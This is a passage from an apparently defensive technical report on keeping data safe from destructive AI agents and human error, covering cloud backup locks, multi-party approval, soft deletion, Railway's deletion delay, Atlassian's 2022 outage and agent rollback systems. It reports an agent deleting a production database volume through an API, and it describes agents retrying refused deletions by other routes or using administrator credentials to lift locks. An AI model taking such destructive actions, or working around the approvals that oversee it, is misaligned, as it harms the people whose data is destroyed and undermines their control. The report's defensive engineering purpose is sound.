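Google's backup vaults work this way for virtual machines. According to Google Cloud, each vault has its own service agent, which is a Google-managed account, not an AI agent. To back up a machine in another project, an administrator gives this account a role in that project. Oracle and SQL Server databases need a different arrangement, in which a backup appliance has permissions on the vault. A company that uses both methods therefore has to audit them separately and include the appliance's credential.

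A backup system that fetches data needs access to production, so some of the risk moves to the backup system. Google advises customers to give the service agent only the permissions it needs and to review those permissions periodically. A production administrator can also withdraw them, which stops new backups but leaves existing ones intact. The longer this goes unnoticed, the more data goes without a backup.

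If a production server has to send its own backups, its credential can be limited to adding new ones, so that ransomware on the server could add files but not overwrite existing backups. James L recommends this for cloud storage, along with refusing all connections when no backup is due, and compares the result to traditional write-once storage.

Whether a credential that can write backups can also destroy them depends on how the storage treats a second file with the same name. Some systems replace the first file, which destroys the earlier backup. S3 keeps both files if the customer has turned on versioning.

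An agent could also cause the system to delete old backups by making too many new ones. Suppose the system keeps the latest 30 backups and a faulty script makes a new one every minute. After half an hour, the system has deleted every backup from before the fault. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead of a fixed number. With a 30-day rule, the script would increase storage costs, but yesterday's backup would still be there.

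### Locks that an administrator can lift

The large cloud providers make backups immutable with locks, which come in different strengths and have names that are easy to confuse.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking files in S3. In one, governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete a locked file or shorten its lock. The request must include an extra header (a line of text) to bypass the lock. The S3 web console adds this header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file in the browser as easily as any other. An agent working from the command line would have to add the header itself, but the instructions for doing so are public.

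S3 also has a legal hold, which protects a file until someone removes the hold. Any user with permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so a legal hold gives little protection against an agent with that permission.

AWS Backup, which manages backups across Amazon's services, has a similar feature called Vault Lock. According to AWS, anyone with sufficient permissions can remove a lock set in governance mode. Azure's equivalent of governance mode is an immutable vault in the "enabled" state. Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations* explains that a user with the Backup Contributor role can turn immutability off unless someone has locked the setting.

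Google Cloud is stricter and prevents anyone, including Google itself, from deleting a backup until the vault's minimum retention period has passed. If the vault is "unlocked", an administrator can shorten that period, but the change affects only backups made afterwards. Azure's "unlocked" state is different because turning off immutability there exposes existing backups too.

| Product | What an administrator can undo | What nobody can undo | Time to correct a mistake |
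|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode | No grace period, but customers can try their settings in governance mode first |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after the grace period | At least 72 hours |
| Azure immutable vault | "Enabled" | "Enabled and locked" | Any time before locking |
| Google backup vault | The minimum period for future backups, before the lock takes effect | The minimum period on existing backups and, once the lock takes effect, any cut in the period for future ones | Until a date the customer chooses, for future backups only |

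Locks that can be removed with a special permission still stop most accidents, because a production credential without that permission cannot remove them. They fail when an agent or thief has a backup administrator's credential.

### Deletion that several people must approve

According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, anyone with a backup administrator's credential can shorten the recovery window, delete backup data and turn off immutability, unless the customer has made certain settings permanent. Multi-user authorization requires a second administrator for these actions.

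Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains the mechanism. A security administrator creates a Resource Guard, a separate object in Azure, and the backup administrator links the vault to it. Suppose the backup administrator later needs to delete some backups:

1. The backup administrator asks the security administrator for a role called Backup MUA Operator on the Resource Guard.
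2. The security administrator grants the role temporarily.
3. The backup administrator sends the delete command, and Azure checks for permission on both the vault and the Resource Guard.
4. The security administrator withdraws the role, or a tool withdraws it after a set time.

An agent with only the backup administrator's login would fail at the third step. But if the security administrator grants the broader Contributor role by mistake, the backup administrator can delete the Resource Guard. Turning off soft deletion or removing the Guard's protection always requires approval, but customers can exempt other operations, including deleting backup data, shortening retention and disabling immutability. An exemption applies to every vault linked to that Guard, so an auditor should test each operation, not just check that a Guard exists.

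Protection also depends on how separate the two administrators are. Microsoft rates it lowest when the vault and the Guard are in the same subscription, and highest when they are in different tenants, which have separate directories of users. The Guard covers only operations on the vault's backups, so an agent can still delete the live data without approval.

Software cannot ensure that the second person reads the request. An approver who sees many routine requests may well approve one without reading it, and an agent's mistaken clean-up would probably look routine. NCSC recommends that approval go through a separate channel agreed in advance, so that an attacker has to compromise a second system. This also helps against agents, provided the agent cannot act in that channel. The approver should see the name, age and number of the backups that the command would delete, not just its stated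 purpose.

### Locks that nobody can lift

In S3's compliance mode, no user can delete a locked file or shorten its lock, not even the root user, the most powerful login in an AWS account. Vault Lock's compliance mode works the same way once its grace period ends, and AWS cannot remove the lock either. According to a reply on Microsoft's support site, neither a subscription's owners nor Azure's support staff can undo a locked setting. An agent with a backup administrator's credential would therefore get an error if it tried to delete locked data.

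The administrator can still destroy such backups by closing the AWS account. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes the contents of its backup vaults, even those under Vault Lock. The customer can reopen the account during those 90 days, so an accidental closure is recoverable. AWS notes that closing the account is the only way to delete an S3 file in compliance mode before its retention period ends.

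Google automatically blocks the deletion of projects that contain immutable backups by placing a lien on them. But Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* warns that a project owner can remove the lien and then delete the project. To prevent this, Google recommends taking the owner role away from users and granting the right to remove liens only temporarily, after a second person approves the request. In Google's example, the right expires after an hour.

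Even a locked backup becomes unreadable if someone destroys its only encryption key, so NCSC suggests that providers let customers keep a spare master key on paper, perhaps in a safe. AWS's logically air-gapped vault, which is permanently in compliance mode, instead encrypts backups with a key that AWS owns, according to *Logically air-gapped vault*. According to a newer edition of that document, customers can also supply their own key, which they are then responsible for protecting.

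Even if the backups survive, the customer may be unable to reach them. AWS describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over the root login of a company's backup account. The locked backups are safe, but the company has to go through AWS Support to regain access to its account. This arrangement meets NCSC's first principle but not its second.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes how a company can restore its backups after losing its main account. The company sets up a second AWS organisation with a recovery account and a team of trusted approvers. If enough of the team vote in favour, the recovery account can restore from the vault. The team approves access for recovery, not the deletion of backups. Since May 2026, approvers have also had to enter a six-digit code sent by email (AWS, 2026). An agent that can read an approver's inbox could read that code,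 so the audit of what the agent can reach should include approvers' inboxes.

### Checking that a lock really works

To test the lock on an S3 file, staff have to try to delete a specific version, which should produce an "Access Denied" error. If they don't name a version, S3 reports success even when the lock is working, because it only adds a delete marker that hides the file and leaves the locked version in place.

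Vault Lock can appear permanent before it is. Its status is "Locked: true" from the start of the grace period, when an administrator can still remove the lock, so staff should also check that the lock date has passed. In AWS's example, a vault created on 24 September 2021 has a lock date of 30 September. On 27 September, its status would already have been "Locked: true", but an administrator could still have removed the lock.

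A lock may also not cover every backup. Vault Lock's retention limits don't apply to backups that were already in the vault, which keep their old expiry dates. According to Microsoft, Azure's immutability does not cover "operational" backups of files, disks and blobs (Azure's equivalent of S3 objects). An assessor should test individual backups, including the oldest and newest.

Badly chosen limits can prevent new backups. If a vault has a minimum retention period of 30 days and the nightly job specifies 14, AWS rejects the backup. An administrator who tightens the lock without changing the job will have no backup from that night. The first thing to check after setting up a lock is whether the next backup arrives.

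### Offline copies

Taking a copy offline removes it from the reach of every credential. NVISO's *Backups & DRP in the ransomware era* (2025), from a security consultancy, compares several ways to do this. A company can connect its backup system only while it makes a backup, or write the data to tapes or removable disks and store them disconnected. It can also keep the backup system running in a separate network zone. This is more convenient but less certain, because it depends on the network's settings and on nobody using the same login in both zones.

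James L's rule is never to have all backups connected at once. Suppose a company has two disks and swaps them every Monday, removing one before it connects the other. An agent that deletes everything it can reach on Thursday may wipe the connected disk, but the other still has Monday's data. The company loses three days of work, or nearly a week if the deletion happens just before the next swap. An offline disk therefore works well as a last resort but not as a replacement for nightly backups.

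Cloud storage has no plug to pull. Refusing connections between backups comes close, but it still relies on whoever controls that setting.

Many companies follow the 3-2-1 rule, which means keeping three copies on two devices, with one offsite. James L points out that the rule does not require any copy to be offline. Code Spaces had offsite backups, and the intruder deleted some of those too.

### When a lock preserves a mistake

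The main objection to a lock nobody can lift is that it also protects data the company needs to delete. If an engineer types 3,650 days instead of 365, each backup will be kept for ten years. AWS warns that if a vault contains backups with the retention period "Always" when the grace period ends, nobody can ever delete them. The company keeps paying for the storage, and may be holding personal data it no longer has a right to keep. The customer in the exchange on Microsoft's support site asked for help removing a lock and was told to wait for the backups to expire or start again with a new vault.

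Agents make this objection stronger. In S3, any user who can set a retention period can also extend one, so an agent with that permission could lock the wrong files for decades. Customers can guard against this by setting a maximum retention period, which AWS supports for both S3 and Vault Lock. A backup job with a retention period above Vault Lock's maximum fails, but a failed job is far easier to fix than a ten-year lock.

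Grace periods give people time to notice an error in the lock. Vault Lock's default minimum of 72 hours is short, since a lock set up at 5 p.m. on a Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Monday. The customer can choose a longer period, and two weeks would allow time to check several backups and the first storage charges. But an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's credential, can remove the lock until the period ends. Google's lock has a similar waiting period, which ends on a date the customer selects.

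A short lock protects recent backups while still letting staff remove unwanted data fairly soon. Microsoft now allows Azure customers to lock backups for less time than they keep them. In its example, a company keeps each backup for 180 days but makes it immutable for only the first 30. If the company backs up daily and an agent deletes every backup it can, about 150 older ones disappear and the newest 30 survive. If staff find that a backup contains something it shouldn't, they have to wait at most 30 days to delete it.

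Backups have to stay locked for longer than the company usually takes to notice damage, or a slow bug could leave damaged data in every protected backup before anyone finds it. A company that often finds problems late could lock its backups for 60 or 90 days, or keep a monthly copy under a separate lock.

S3's variable retention suits data whose useful life nobody can predict. The customer places a hold on a file and chooses a retention period, such as 30 days. The file stays protected while the hold lasts and for 30 days after someone releases it. If an agent releases the hold by mistake on 1 June, it cannot delete the file before 1 July, and it cannot bring that date forward by shortening the retention period.

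A sensible arrangement for most companies is to keep recent backups in an account that production cannot reach, under a short lock that nobody can lift. Older backups can have a lock that staff can lift with a second person's approval when they have good reason to remove data. The company may then be unable to remove a person's data from a locked recent backup for up to 30 days, and whether that is acceptable depends on the law on erasure.

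## Making deleted data wait before it is destroyed

Locked backups make a permanent loss less likely, but restoring from one loses every change made since the last backup and can take days. If a system holds deleted data for a while before destroying it, staff can reverse a mistaken deletion and recover the data as it was when the command ran. How well this works depends on where the data is held and whether every delete command sends it there.

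### Trash, soft deletion and lazy deletion

Suppose a customer of an invoicing service deletes an invoice. The service moves it to a trash folder, where the customer can restore it. If the customer empties the trash, the service marks the invoice as deleted and hides it, but support staff can still restore it. Google does this for its most popular productivity applications and says the support work would otherwise be untenable.

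The company's developers can also delete the wrong invoices by mistake, for example with a faulty clean-up job. If the job uses the service's own delete function, the invoices stay in the database with a mark that the developers can remove. But if the job sends its delete command straight to the database, it bypasses the mark, and the company can no longer see or restore the invoices. If the database provider practises lazy deletion, it still keeps them for up to a few weeks.

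The table follows Google's account of which mistakes each arrangement covers.

| Where the data waits | Who can restore it | Main defence against | Second defence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | The user | Users' mistakes | |
| Soft deletion in the application | The application's administrators and support staff | Developers' mistakes | Users' mistakes |
| Lazy deletion by the provider | The provider | Mistakes by the provider's own engineers | Mistakes by customers' developers |

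An agent can make a mistake at any of these levels, depending on which interface it uses. If it deletes messages from a mailbox the way a person would, they go to the trash. If it has the database password, it can bypass both the trash and soft deletion. The PocketOS agent sent its command to the hosting provider, so a trash folder in PocketOS's own software could not have helped.

A company can close part of this gap with database permissions. Soft deletion only marks a row as deleted, so the application's usual account doesn't need permission to delete rows, and only the job that purges old data does. The restricted accounts that Kaya and colleagues tested on PostgreSQL still had this permission, which is largely why they prevented so few losses. An agent using the application's account without this permission could not remove a row, though it could still overwrite one.

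Version history saved the law professor's files on Dropbox, but it is not a reliable substitute for soft deletion. Google found it useful mainly for repairing corrupted data. It did not help with most accidental deletions, because some systems remove an item's earlier versions when someone deletes the item. Anyone who relies on version history should delete a test file and check that its old versions are still there.

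Customers can't assume their provider uses lazy deletion either. Google advises against long delays in systems with a lot of short-lived data, where they are expensive, and in systems that promise to destroy deleted data promptly.

### Railway's 48-hour delay, step by step

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, has published an unusually detailed description of a delayed deletion, with simplified code. According to Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, this is what happens when a customer deletes a volume in the dashboard:

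1. The customer submits the deletion as part of a set of changes, which Railway calls a patch. Railway's server checks that the customer has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the customer must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if the account uses it.
2. The server starts a workflow, a background process that can resume after a crash. The workflow records a deletion time 48 hours ahead in the volume's database entry.
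3. The workflow emails the administrators about the coming deletion.
4. It then waits for 48 hours or until it receives a signal.
5. If someone cancels, the workflow clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. If nobody cancels, another workflow detaches the volume from the services that use it, destroys the data on the disk and tidies up the database entries.

Much of this is worth copying. The email reaches people who may not know that a deletion was requested, which matters when an agent has sent the command. If an error interrupts the wait, the workflow clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so the volume stays in place.

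The code has weaker safeguards before the wait begins. The function that starts the deletion checks a flag requesting a delay, the user's identity and the patch's identifier. If the flag is off or either of the other two is missing, the function deletes the volume immediately, so a forgotten setting or an incomplete request is enough to skip the wait.

This default is dangerous because the requests that most need a delay are the least likely to get one. A person working in the dashboard has a user account and has just created a patch, but a script or agent that sends a single delete command may have neither to include, and probably nobody is watching it.

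This function could explain the PocketOS deletion, since the agent's API call contained a volume's ID and no patch, but that is an inference. Abdelwahab wrote that the call went through a "legacy endpoint" and did not connect it to this function. Older code with no delay would have had the same effect.

A safer function would delay the deletion or refuse the request if information was missing. It would delete immediately only if the request explicitly asked for that and the credential had a separate permission for it. Data affected by an incomplete request would then stay in storage for up to 48 more hours.

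The wait can also end early. Abdelwahab describes signals that may "cancel or override" the deletion, and in the published code an override starts the purge at once. In any similar system, it matters who can send such a signal. Railway's customers apparently cannot end the wait early. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, Railway told alfer-svg (2026) that neither the customer nor Railway's staff could shorten the 48 hours.

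### When the API skipped the wait

Until the end of April 2026, Railway's delay covered volumes that customers deleted in the dashboard but not those they deleted through the API. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described deletion through the API as permanent. But someone who had used the undo link in the dashboard could easily have expected to be able to undo an API deletion too, and an agent that hadn't read that page would have had no warning.

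On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a production volume this way. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a PostgreSQL database that would not start because two volumes were competing for the same folder. The customer deleted one of them through the API to end the conflict, but it turned out to hold the production data. The post does not mention an agent.

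The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from before the deletion. An employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The customer would have received an email with a restoration link if the same mistake had been made there. The thread later closed automatically, with no report that the customer had recovered the data.

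Two weeks later, Railway did recover PocketOS's data after the same kind of API call, so its internal disaster copies may have included the earlier customer's volume too. A delay that lets customers cancel a deletion themselves is more dependable than a copy they have to ask the provider for.

Railway changed the API within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also wait 48 hours before being destroyed. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups. On 5 May, another customer accidentally deleted a production volume and asked for help in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). This time, Railway told the customer to check the account's email for a link to restore the volume.

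Railway's *Backups* documentation contains the caveat that Crane quoted, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It does not mention a delay, so the backups may be destroyed immediately. Customers who depend on them should test this by wiping a throwaway volume and trying to recover its backups.

### When people don't know that the data is waiting

The new delay confused at least one customer. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that a volume left over from moving a database was still on the list after Railway's command-line tool printed that it had deleted the volume and the API returned "true". The customer tried five times in all, once by attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service, although the volume was already in its 48-hour wait. The customer suggested that a message such as "queued for deletion" would have ended the search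 for a fix at the first attempt.

That same month, alfer-svg made a similar series of attempts and then asked Railway's staff to delete the volume by hand. The project also contained a live production volume with a very similar name, which the customer had to ask the staff not to touch. Each extra attempt in such a project risks deleting the wrong volume. Agents may be especially prone to this because a deletion that seems to have failed could lead them to try another method, as refused commands sometimes did in the tests by Kaya and colleagues.

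The reply to a delete command should therefore give the data's new state, the purge date and how to cancel the purge. People also need to see which data is waiting to be purged. meirelon pointed out that Railway's dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, so a volume without a service doesn't appear there. The emailed link was the only obvious way to cancel the deletion of such a volume.

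Deleted data that is waiting to be destroyed can also block new work. A customer on Railway's free plan wrote in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a deleted volume still counted towards the plan's storage limit, so the customer could not create its replacement. Railway offered no way to force the deletion. A button to do so would solve this problem, but an agent short of space could then easily destroy the data for good. A provider could instead exclude waiting data from the limit, perhaps up to some maximum.

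### What Atlassian's backups could not do quickly

Atlassian makes software for organising work, such as Jira. In April 2022 it had immutable backups going back 30 days and could restore any single database to a chosen moment. On 5 April, one of its scripts deleted 883 sites, each holding the Atlassian products that a customer used. Atlassian (2022) reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some were without their sites for up to 14 days.

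The script was supposed to remove an outdated app from the sites that still had it. The team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of the app's identifiers. Atlassian's deletion API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever an identifier referred to, without warning. Reviewers checked which API call the script made but not whether the identifiers were the right kind. A test run couldn't reveal the mistake because the identifiers did not exist in the test environment. A first production run on 30 sites had gone well, but it used an earlier, correct list of identifiers.

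A second mistake made the deletion permanent. TechRadar quoted Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, as saying that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently. Staff normally used the first, recoverable mode and needed the other only when the law or a contract required them to remove data. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* also reported that the script ran in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list. In the recoverable mode, the same list would probably still have taken the sites offline, but Atlassian would not have needed its backups to restore them.

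The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01, deleting about 38 sites a minute. A customer opened the first support ticket at 07:46. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had about 575 sites left to delete at that point. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard process. Staff did not connect the ticket to the script until 08:53, which was 52 minutes after it had finished. A waiting period would have given them days to make that connection before any data was destroyed.

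Restoring the sites was slow because each database held the data of many customers, most of whom were still using it. Returning a whole database to an earlier moment would have undone those customers' work, so Atlassian's staff had to extract the affected customers' data from the backups and put it back into running systems, across all the services that made up a site. They had done this for single sites but had no tools to restore hundreds at once. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, and Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, which these customers no longer had.

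Atlassian used two methods in turn:

| | Building a new site | Re-creating the deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Over 30, many at the same time |
| Time needed | About 48 hours for a batch of sites | About 12 hours for a site |
| Dates | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

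The main difference was whether a site kept its original identifiers. Many of Atlassian's systems stored a site's identifier in their own records, as did apps made by other companies. A new site had a new identifier, so staff had to find and update all those references and coordinate with the app makers. Keeping the original identifiers removed more than half of the steps.

Counting sites overstates the speedup, because the sites restored by the first method had far more users on average. Measured by users, Atlassian restored about 5% a day with the first method and 12% a day with the second. Some of that improvement must have come from practice and better automation. Even so, Atlassian estimated that the first method alone would have taken three weeks.

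Atlassian concluded that all its systems should use soft deletion. It immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites and planned to try each new deletion on its own sites before extending it gradually to customers. Staff would also have to test that they could reverse a soft deletion before running it in production. By August, Atlassian had also reduced the number of services that could delete sites or products, according to its progress report (Atlassian, 2022).

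The next control Atlassian announced was a 14-day delay before a site is deleted. During the delay, the system suspends the site so that nobody can use it. Site administrators see a notice and can ask for the site back. If nobody asks, the system deletes the site after the 14 days.

Suspending the 883 sites before deleting them would not have prevented the outage of 5 April, because customers cannot use a suspended site. But the data, identifiers and contact details would have stayed in place, and staff could have focused on lifting the suspensions. Atlassian has not published how long that takes for hundreds of sites, though it should be much faster than rebuilding them from backups.

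Suspending a site immediately also helps people discover a mistake. In April, a customer complained within eight minutes because their site had stopped working. If deleted data stayed usable until the purge, the first complaints would come too late to cancel it. Suspension works less well for data that people rarely use. Many of the sites that Atlassian deleted were inactive, and their owners might not notice a 14-day suspension.

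### Default waiting periods at cloud providers

Several cloud services now offer a waiting period, but not all of them turn it on by default. The table gives the settings from the providers' documentation. Tigris is a company that offers file storage compatible with Amazon's S3.

| Service | On without any set-up? | Default wait | Possible settings | Can a customer purge early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
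| Google Cloud Storage | Yes | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | No |
| Azure Blob Storage | Only in accounts created through the web portal | 7 days | 1 to 365 days, or off | Not by deleting the object again |
| Azure Key Vault | Yes | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Yes, with a separate permission, unless purge protection is on |
| AWS Recycle Bin for disk volumes | No | None | 1 to 7 days | No |
| AWS Recycle Bin for snapshots and machine images | No | None | 1 to 365 days | No |
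| Tigris | No | 7 days once turned on | Up to 90 days | Yes |
| Railway volumes | Yes | 48 hours | Fixed | No |

Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, explain that Google turned on soft deletion for every customer because accidental deletions are so common. Google also applied the seven-day window to existing buckets, so customers who had never heard of soft deletion were protected too.

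According to Microsoft, Azure turns on soft deletion by default for storage accounts created in the web portal, but not for those created with PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool. Agents usually work from the command line, so a storage account that an agent creates will probably start without soft deletion. Railway's dashboard and API used to differ in a similar way, but Azure's difference arises when someone creates the account, perhaps months before anyone deletes anything. Companies can avoid this problem by creating accounts from a template that turns soft deletion on.

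Amazon's Recycle Bin does nothing until a customer writes a retention rule. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that each rule applies to one type of resource in one region. If a company protects its disks in Ireland and later starts a database server in Frankfurt, it needs another rule there. According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, when someone deletes a resource that doesn't match a rule, AWS deletes it permanently. The first rule for a type of resource may take a while to become active, so it is worth deleting a spare disk to check that it appears in the bin.

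*Extending immutability* (Iaso, 2026) describes Tigris's version. When a customer deletes a file, the system moves the file's record, which holds its name, size and location, to a separate area. The contents stay where they are, and restoring the file moves the record back. Iaso says one of the main uses is protecting against agents that decide to fix a problem by deleting production data.

However, customers have to turn on soft deletion for each bucket. They can reverse the ForceDeleteBucket command in a bucket with soft deletion, but in any other bucket it is permanent, and Iaso warns that Tigris's support staff cannot help. An agent that has used the command safely on one bucket could therefore permanently delete another.

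The waiting period also has to cover whatever someone deletes. Microsoft says soft deletion for blobs doesn't protect them if someone deletes their container or the whole storage account. Containers need their own soft-deletion setting. Google Cloud's soft deletion covers both files and buckets, but customers can't use it to restore anything after they delete the project.

In both services, a change to the waiting period applies only to later deletions. If an agent deletes files on Monday and turns off soft deletion on Tuesday, Monday's files stay recoverable for their original seven days. Soft deletion does not protect files it deletes after the change.

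### Rules for designing a waiting period

The same delay should apply by default to deletions made through the dashboard, the command-line tool, the API and infrastructure programs such as Terraform. As Railway's customers discovered, the documentation for one interface does not show whether the others delay deletions too. An assessor can test this by creating a throwaway resource for each interface, deleting it there and then trying to restore it. For services like Azure Blob Storage, the assessor should also create the test accounts in different ways, because the defaults depend on how an account was created.

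Purging data early should require a different permission from deleting it. In Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, deleting a key only puts it into the waiting state, and a user needs the purge permission to destroy it before the waiting period ends. Microsoft compares this to requiring a quorum, since a company can give the two permissions to different people. An agent that has only the delete permission then cannot destroy a key before the waiting period ends.

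The separation fails if one login has both permissions. In Key Vault, the owner of an Azure subscription can purge as well as delete, so an agent running with the owner's login could do both within seconds. Purge protection prevents this by making everyone wait the full period, but customers have to turn it on. AWS and Google don't let customers purge early, which is safer against agents but leaves a company no quick way to remove something it must erase.

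A company can give more people permission to restore data, because a mistaken restore usually does little damage. In Google Cloud Storage, a restored file may replace a newer one with the same name, but the system keeps the newer file as an old version or in the soft-deleted state. The greater risk is that nobody on duty has permission to restore data. According to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026), users cannot see or restore volumes in the bin until an administrator gives them permission. A company should grant this permission before an accident, particularly if the wait is only a day or two.

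A restored item should keep its original identifiers, since other systems use them to find it. Atlassian's experience shows how much work this can save. A volume restored from Amazon's Recycle Bin keeps its ID, and Tigris restores the same record. Google Cloud instead restores a file by making a new copy with the same name, so programs that look for the file by name will find it, but a program that recorded the exact version number may not.

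According to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*, nobody can restore a soft-deleted bucket while another bucket is using its name. An agent that creates an empty replacement for a missing bucket would therefore block the restore until someone deleted the replacement. Key Vault avoids this by reserving a deleted vault's name until the waiting period ends.

Restoring deleted data may not restore the settings around it. When a customer recovers a deleted key vault, Microsoft does not restore the roles that gave people and programs access to it, so an administrator has to assign them again. Google Cloud warns that a restored bucket may have lost its tags. A bucket restored from the command line also comes back without its files, which need a separate restore. A recovery test should therefore continue until the application can read the restored data, because an empty bucket can still reappear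 in the list of buckets.

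## Saving a copy before an agent changes anything

A waiting period protects only deleted data. An agent can do as much harm by overwriting a file or setting a thousand prices to zero, and a trash folder doesn't keep the old versions. Another defence is to save a checkpoint before the agent changes anything. The checkpoint records the agent's working environment at that moment, and a rollback restores it if the result is wrong.

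Saving a checkpoint works best when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with its own files and programs, because the checkpoint then has to include only what is in the sandbox. Databases and outside services are not in the sandbox, so they need other methods.

Research on agents has mostly neglected the subject. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. It found that most effort had gone into storing and retrieving that state, and described rollback as "the rarest capability". The survey covers only a selection of research and excludes commercial products. Several systems for undoing an agent's work appeared in 2026.

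### How copy-on-write makes a checkpoint cheap

Copying a 10 GB project before every command would take far too long. Copy-on-write avoids this by copying data only when something is about to change it:

1. The sandbox starts with the project in a read-only layer and an empty writable layer on top.
2. When the agent edits a settings file, the system copies that file into the writable layer and changes the copy. The original stays underneath.
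3. To make a checkpoint, the system freezes the writable layer and puts a new, empty one on top. It copies no files.
4. The agent deletes a folder of invoices. The top layer records that the folder is gone, but the invoices remain in the layers below.
5. To roll back, the system removes the top layer, and the invoices reappear.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox on this principle. They found that one step by a coding agent changed about 0.005% of the stored file data on average, which would be half a megabyte in a 10 GB project. It changed 12.2% of the memory of running programs, so DeltaBox treats memory similarly, keeping a frozen copy of the program that shares unchanged memory with the live one.

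DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to make each checkpoint, and did this while the agent was waiting for the model's next reply. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy was no longer in memory. On the same programming tasks, the existing sandbox E2B needed about 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback. Copying the files back and repeating the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

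Dong and colleagues wanted agents to try many solutions quickly and did not test recovery from accidents. Fast checkpoints are still useful for recovery, because a system that can save one before every command doesn't have to guess which commands are dangerous.

Layers use few resources, but like change-only snapshots, they are useless without the data beneath them. Deleting a volume can therefore destroy both a project and all its checkpoints.

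### Restoring the files and the agent's context together

Dong and colleagues explain why a rollback has to restore running programs as well as files. If it restores only the files, a program may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program resumes with files that have changed since its checkpoint.

The text the model works from, called the agent's context, contains the instructions, the commands so far and their results. It can also fail to match the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the context and the workspace files at each step. The agent can ask for a list of checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

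AgentRewind was tested on 82 long engineering tasks, with GPT-5.4 run three times under each arrangement. The first four rows of the table compare ways of dealing with a failed attempt, and the last three show results with one part of AgentRewind removed.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
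| Carry on, with a second model blocking actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than having no rollback, because the agent resumed with a description of the files that no longer matched what was on disk. A chat tool that lets a user rewind the conversation but not the files could cause the same problem.

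The safety reviewer's poor result gives limited support for undo over prevention. The experiment counted completed tasks, not any harm the reviewer prevented. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the reviewer made little difference, as 36.2% of tasks were completed with it and 33.7% without it.

In one task, an agent lost data by overwriting files, which soft deletion would probably have missed. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini in all three arrangements described here, had to repair a program for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged for use in tests. In the first arrangement, the agent carried on from its mistakes. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images, and the damaged files it later made to replace them differed from the originals. In the second, the agent started again after each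 failure, which restored the originals but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. In the third, the agent used AgentRewind. It made the same mistake, returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

In these tests, a checking program sent the agent a message with the requirement it had failed and a request to consider rolling back. An agent that deletes the wrong customer folder may get no such message, and then nothing would prompt it to roll back. A person therefore needs to be able to order a rollback too.

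In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a separate language model, the reviewer, decide whether to roll back. The agent can only request a rollback, and the reviewer also checks its progress at intervals in case it has missed a problem. The whole system raised average success rates by at most 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks, but that gain reflects how the system chooses checkpoints and keeps lessons from failed attempts as well as the reviewer.

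Rolling back an agent's files and context can still leave material from the abandoned attempt in the model server's memory. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an audit of servers that keep a working memory of the conversation to save computation. After a rollback, the leftover material changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained it. Rebuilding the server's memory fixed every case.

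A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already completed, such as sending an invoice. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab prevents this by giving the agent a saved response instead of performing the action again.

### Undoing one change in a shared database

A production database has many users, unlike a sandbox, which usually has one. Suppose that at 10:00 an agent deletes a shop's table of discount codes. By 11:00, customers have placed 180 orders, which go into another table in the same database. If staff then restore the whole database to its 09:59 state, they recover the discount codes but lose the 180 orders. The card company still has a record of the payments, so the shop has taken money for orders that are missing from its database.

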